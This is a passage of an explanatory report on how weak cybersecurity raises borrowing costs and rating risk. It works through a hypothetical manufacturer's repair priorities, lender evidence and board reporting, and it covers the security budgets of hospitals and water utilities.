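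A reasonable starting estimate of the manufacturer's extra borrowing cost is therefore 4 to 13 basis points before any attack, and 20 to 50 on whatever it refinances in the year after a serious one. The pre-attack cost could be zero if the manufacturer's security has been equally poor for years and its lenders have never asked about it.

If lenders charge for cyber risk only when they are paying attention to it, Moody's warning could help cause the rise in borrowing costs it predicts, because the warning and the attacks of autumn 2026 may make more lenders pay attention.

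Such a change would be hard to detect in one company's bonds. EconoTimes reported that investment-grade spreads rose by 11 basis points during that autumn's fall in share prices, about as much as the whole effect that Choi and colleagues estimated. An analyst should compare the manufacturer's spread with those of similar companies over the same weeks. For larger borrowers, the price of a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the borrower defaults, can show whether investors reacted within days of an attack. A treasurer negotiating a loan can ask each bank whether the company's security affected the rate it offered.

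## Reducing the risk and showing it to lenders, agencies and the board

The manufacturer's treasurer now estimates that weak security adds 4 to 13 basis points of interest, or $0.3 million to $0.9 million a year. A single four-week outage would cost $56.9 million, so the company should choose repairs by how much damage they prevent and treat lower interest as a secondary benefit. Several of the best repairs cost little. Others are expensive and take months, and the borrowers with the weakest defenses are often the least able to pay for them.

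### The order of the work

The first step is to find every system that outsiders can reach, because forgotten systems don't get patched. The manufacturer can compare its own records with an outside scan, investigate any system that appears in only one of them, and give each system a named owner. If nobody claims a system, as with the forgotten test machine, the company can probably switch it off.

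The next step is to fix the known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) that outsiders can reach, starting with the oldest. Criminals already know how to exploit them and fixes exist, so a few days' work closes some of the easiest ways in. The VPN flaw in the manufacturer's six offices is only 12 days old, but it belongs in the same week's work because attackers can often exploit such systems without a password. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* recommends checking whether an old KEV gives attackers a working route to important systems, and fixing only those that do. That is a sensible way to rank hundreds of flaws, but it doesn't justify leaving the rest open permanently, since the FBI has warned of AI agents that combine several minor errors to take over a system.

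The experts TechTarget interviewed also list removing unneeded connections and access rights among the first things to do. A patch fixes one flaw, but closing an unneeded connection also protects against flaws nobody has discovered yet. If the manufacturer can take 300 of its 1,200 systems off the internet, its security team has a quarter fewer to watch. Having fewer administrators leaves fewer passwords worth stealing. The consulting firm Bain & Company also recommends login checks that a fake website can't capture. It says they prevent over 99 percent of identity-based attacks but gives no source for the figure.

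Dividing the network comes later because it usually takes months and new equipment. It keeps an intruder from moving freely, which limits the damage when other defenses fail. Suppose three equal plants account for the 60 percent of sales that an attack would stop. If each plant had a separate network and the attack reached only one, the earnings lost over four weeks would fall from $36.9 million to $12.3 million. Leverage would peak at 3.6 instead of 4.2. For banks, Moody's favors a "zero trust" design, in which the network checks every request for access, even from a device already inside.

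The company should then practice restoring its main systems from backups. A full test makes more sense once the network has internal barriers, because an intruder who can move anywhere in it may also destroy the backups. But a company that has never restored anything should try restoring one important system in the first week, since it may have no working backups.

Suppliers come last only because the company has the least control over them. In Moody's 2025 survey of 228 banks, 94 percent had agreements requiring critical suppliers to report incidents or flaws promptly, and a manufacturer can ask for the same terms. Moody's also suggests using fewer suppliers, since each one is a possible way in for attackers. But a company with a single supplier loses more when that supplier fails, as many clinics found when Change Healthcare went offline.

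There is some evidence that these measures protect organizations. Bain & Company cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos couldn't reliably attack well-defended organizations on its own. That evidence is from the spring, and two models have since solved the institute's hardest simulation. The National Cyber Security Centre gave more recent support for the same basic measures in November, when it said that good practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

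### When a patch would stop production

Factories and utilities depend on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Patching these computers may require stopping the equipment, and some are so old that no patch exists. Fitch Ratings' *Operational Technology Cyberattacks Are a Credit Risk for Utilities* (2022) argues that an attack on these computers is more likely to affect credit than an attack on office systems, partly because a long interruption reduces cash flow.

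Bain & Company advises companies to strictly separate equipment that can't be patched from other networks, limit its exposure to the internet and monitor it for unusual behavior. For an old computer that runs a metal press, the manufacturer could block all internet traffic, let a few named engineers connect through a secured gateway, and set an alert for commands sent at odd hours. It should also keep a spare computer with a copy of the settings.

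If a patch does exist, the company has to decide whether to stop the line for it. Suppose an unplanned stop would cost $150,000 and the next planned shutdown is eight weeks away. If an attack through the flaw would cost $56.9 million, stopping now pays when the chance of that attack during the eight weeks exceeds

$150,000 / $56.9 million = 0.26 percent

If the manufacturer has a 14 percent chance of a damaging attack each year and one in five such attacks is severe, its chance of a severe attack by any route in eight weeks is only about 0.4 percent. A single flaw would have to account for most of the company's risk to justify the stop. A known exploited vulnerability that outsiders can reach might account for that much, but a flaw on a well-isolated computer wouldn't, so isolating the computer first will often let the company wait for the planned shutdown.

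Managers should also review the exceptions they signed in earlier years. Bain & Company points out that companies accepted many flaws because exploiting them took too much effort, and that AI has greatly reduced that effort.

### Fitch's advice to hospitals and water utilities

In August 2026, Fitch Ratings published analyses of hospitals and water utilities, which attract attackers because they use old technology and can't tolerate long outages. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Fitch finds that organizations are most likely to keep their ratings after an attack if they can respond well, have plans for continuing to operate, and have "ratings headroom", meaning enough financial strength to absorb the stress without a downgrade.

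Hospitals often incur their largest costs while recovering from a cyberattack. Dyrda writes that healthcare organizations take an average of nine months to identify and contain a breach, about five and a half weeks longer than the global average. Until systems work normally, bills go out late and staff do the computers' work by hand. Gerry Glombicki of Fitch sees the sector's main weakness as its "limited tolerance for disruption" rather than its technology.

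The US health department has proposed rules that would require hospitals to encrypt data, divide their networks, test their defenses every year and restore systems within 72 hours. Fitch treats such rules as a minimum. A hospital could comply with all of them and still lack the money to get through a slow recovery.

A water utility with little cash can pay for better security only by raising its rates, which is politically difficult even in normal times. If an attack interrupts the water supply or exposes customers' data, the public may lose confidence in the managers and oppose any increase, leaving the utility unable to raise money when it needs more.

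Headroom and fast recovery can substitute for each other, as the manufacturer's figures show. It loses about $9.2 million of earnings each week of the outage and spends $20 million on the response. Without insurance, it would reach its bank's leverage limit of 4.0 after about three weeks. It could stay within the limit through a four-week outage by repaying about $45 million of debt beforehand or by learning to recover a week sooner.

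Fitch concludes that resilience matters more than prevention, but its evidence is incomplete. Rating analysts can see which victims kept their ratings, but not the attacks that good defenses prevented. The manufacturer can halve its chance of a downgrade by halving either the chance of a damaging attack or the chance that such an attack leads to a downgrade, so it should start with whichever is cheaper to reduce. Recovery helps more against attacks that the manufacturer's own patching couldn't stop, such as one that arrives through a supplier. Prevention also avoids the many losses too small to concern an agency.

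### What to bring to a rating meeting or loan negotiation

A borrower should bring evidence that an outsider could check, such as:

- a recent outside scan, with the borrower's corrections and a closing date for each remaining KEV
- the record of the latest recovery test, including what failed and how long each system took
- a month-by-month cash forecast for a four-week outage, with and without an insurance payment
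- audit findings on security, with proof of the repairs
- the company's rules on employees' use of AI tools

The audit findings matter because a rating agency may treat a known problem left unfixed as a sign of bad management. Industrial Cyber's *Fitch Ratings says EPA requirements could lead to rising costs* quotes Fitch's warning to water systems that unfixed deficiencies could hurt the agency's view of their governance. Those deficiencies could also contribute to a negative rating action if a breach then weakened a system's finances or disrupted supply.

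Setting rules on the use of AI tools is an inexpensive way for an issuer to avoid looking worse than others. Carrier Management (2025) reports that many organizations in Moody's survey had no such rules, which makes employees more likely to paste confidential data into public chatbots. Of the banks surveyed, 94 percent had a formal policy.

The manufacturer may gain more by negotiating a bank loan's conditions than its interest rate. Saving 13 basis points on the $240 million it refinances in a year is worth about $0.3 million annually, and no study has measured how much a clean scan lowers a borrower's spread. If the bank instead agreed not to deduct one-off response costs from earnings in its leverage test, leverage after an uninsured four-week outage would count as 3.8 rather than 4.2. The company would stay within its limit and could still draw on its credit line.

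### A one-page report for the board

Chris Cochran of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told TechTarget that security chiefs should open their reports with the systems that earn money, how long the company could manage without them and where its resilience falls short, rather than with vulnerabilities and patching figures. To show whether the financial exposure is growing or shrinking, he suggests then reporting exploitable exposure, patch delay, privileged access and tested recovery time.

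The manufacturer's page could open with three facts. Ordering and production systems support 60 percent of its sales. Without insurance, it could lose them for about three weeks before breaking the limit in its loan. In the latest test, restoring them took 26 days. A table with Cochran's measures would follow, here with invented entries:

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
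| Exploitable exposure: KEVs that outsiders can reach | 9 | 2, both with signed exceptions | 0 |
| Patch delay: median for closed KEVs, and age of the oldest open one | 30 days; 400 days | 9 days; 160 days | 7 days; 21 days |
| Privileged access: accounts with administrator rights | 85, of which 30 lack a second login check | 40, all with a second check | 25 |
| Tested recovery time: ordering and production | Never tested | 26 days | 14 days |

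The first three measures have improved a great deal, so the board's next decision is about recovery. A 26-day outage without insurance would still raise leverage to about 4.2. If the company met its 14-day target, leverage would peak at 3.8.

Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, would talk to boards less about technology than about how the basic assumptions have changed. Companies have less time to patch and should expect more attacks. He hopes the link between security and the cost of capital will help security chiefs get money "without having to fight for every penny", because boards know they have to satisfy rating agencies.

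He may well be right about boards, but a security chief could easily oversell the point. Better security doesn't guarantee a better rating, and the interest at stake for the manufacturer is less than $1 million a year. A finance chief who works that out may distrust the rest of the request. The risk of an outage that cuts off the company's credit line is a stronger argument.

Security chiefs who want a template can use a free briefing that the two experts' organizations published with other groups in April. According to the SANS Institute (2026), it contains a risk register, 11 priority actions and a framework for briefing boards. More than 60 people contributed and over 250 security chiefs reviewed it in a single weekend, so it reflects expert opinion at the time, not trial results.

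### Looking safer without being safer

If lenders rely on outside scans, companies have a reason to fix what the scanner detects and neglect the rest. A clean scan would become less useful to lenders as more companies did this. An average patching time can also mislead because it can hide one old unpatched flaw, so the sample report includes the age of the oldest open KEV.

An organization that hasn't tested its recovery plan may not discover a problem like Hamilton's failed backups until an attack. Restoring a few files proves little, so a useful test rebuilds a whole system on clean machines and checks that it works with the organization's other systems. A real recovery will probably take longer than the test, because investigators first have to make sure that the intruder has gone.

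### What better defenses cost

In May, Moody's cited an estimate by Bain & Company that many organizations will need to increase security spending "by up to two times their current levels or more". This seems to mean that they may have to double it, but "up to" and "or more" together set no minimum or maximum. Bain bases the estimate on its experience with large clients, to whom it sells cybersecurity advice.

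Most organizations in Bain's 2025 survey planned to increase security spending by about 10 percent a year, which would double it in about seven years. The consulting firm BCG reports that spending grew by 12 percent in 2025, a rate that would double it in about six years. But most security chiefs expected the increases due to AI to last only another year or two.

Companies spend an average of 0.69 percent of revenue on cybersecurity, according to research that Bain cites. For the manufacturer, that would be $13.8 million a year. Doubling that spending would cost another $13.8 million, about 15 times the most the company might save in interest. The expense would also reduce EBITDA and raise leverage from 3.0 to 3.2, so until an attack came, the company would look slightly weaker to lenders.

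The manufacturer's expected loss is only about $8 million a year, even assuming every damaging attack is severe, so the extra spending might not pay for itself even if it prevented every attack. It could pay for itself if attacks would otherwise drive customers away for good, because those losses would continue for years. A badly defended company may also spend much less than average now, in which case doubling its spending would cost less.

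The manufacturer would do better to judge each repair separately than to aim for a total. If practice shortened a severe outage from four weeks to two, the company would save $18.5 million in lost earnings. With a 2.8 percent chance of a severe attack each year, that saving is worth about $0.5 million annually. Recovery tests costing $200,000 a year would be worthwhile even without any benefit to the company's credit.

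### Borrowers that can't afford the repairs

Higher borrowing costs could leave borrowers with weak cyberdefenses less to spend on security, which would keep their defenses weak. This effect is slight for the manufacturer. An extra 13 basis points on all its debt would cost $0.9 million a year, or about 7 percent of an average security budget for a company its size, and an extra 50 basis points would cost about 26 percent. But near the bottom of the rating scale, where each notch adds well over 100 basis points, a one-notch downgrade on the same debt would cost more than half of that budget.

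A downward spiral is therefore plausible mainly for borrowers that are already in financial trouble. Lenders can help prevent it and have reason to, because they also lose money if the borrower fails. A $5 million loan to divide the manufacturer's network would add only 0.02 to its leverage.

For many hospitals, thin margins are a bigger obstacle than interest. *Hospitals see financial gains, but the clouds are forming* (Southwick, 2026) reports that Fitch's median operating margin for nonprofit hospitals was 1.5 percent in fiscal 2025. Spending another 0.69 percent of revenue on security would use up nearly half of that margin. But the median hospital had enough cash to operate for 212 days, so it could pay for improvements from its reserves. Weaker hospitals may not have that choice. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit hospital sector to notch modest margin gains in 2026* reports that Fitch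 puts 15 percent of nonprofit systems in a deteriorating group.

Fitch has become less worried about the cost of security at the hospitals it rates. In 2021, it found that ransom payments and efforts to strengthen defenses were reducing hospitals' financial flexibility, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2021). In August 2026, Fitch considered the proposed federal rules, which the health department expects to cost $33 billion over five years. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Fitch expected no rating actions even in a stress test at twice the cost, partly because its rated hospitals had already made many of the changes. This finding offers little reassurance to a small, unrated hospital that is starting from scratch.

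The contrast between large and small borrowers is even sharper among water systems. Fitch Ratings' *Fitch-Rated U.S. Water and Sewer Utilities Resilient to Cyber Risks* (2024) reports a median rating of AA+ for the utilities it covers, most of them large. But according to Microsoft, more than 97 percent of the 156,000 U.S. public water systems serve fewer than 10,000 customers, and many have aging equipment and hardly any security staff. In 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency found that over 70 percent of the systems it inspected were violating a security section of the Safe Drinking Water Act, according to the Aspen Institute's *Cybersecurity on Tap*.

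Small systems have few customers to share a fixed cost. A security specialist who costs $120,000 a year would add $100 to each household's annual bill in a system with 1,200 households, but 30 cents in one with 400,000. Water Finance & Management's *Cyber events could pose ‘material risk’ to water, sewer utility credit* also describes Fitch's concern that spending on cyber risk could delay other infrastructure work.

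A small utility can still manage some of the most useful measures. Listing its systems, closing unused remote connections and practicing manual operation mostly take staff time. The American Water Works Association's *Cybersecurity a top priority for utilities, report finds* points to free help from the association, including a tool that gives each utility a prioritized list of controls. To hire a permanent specialist, a small utility would probably need a grant, higher rates or neighboring utilities willing to share the salary.
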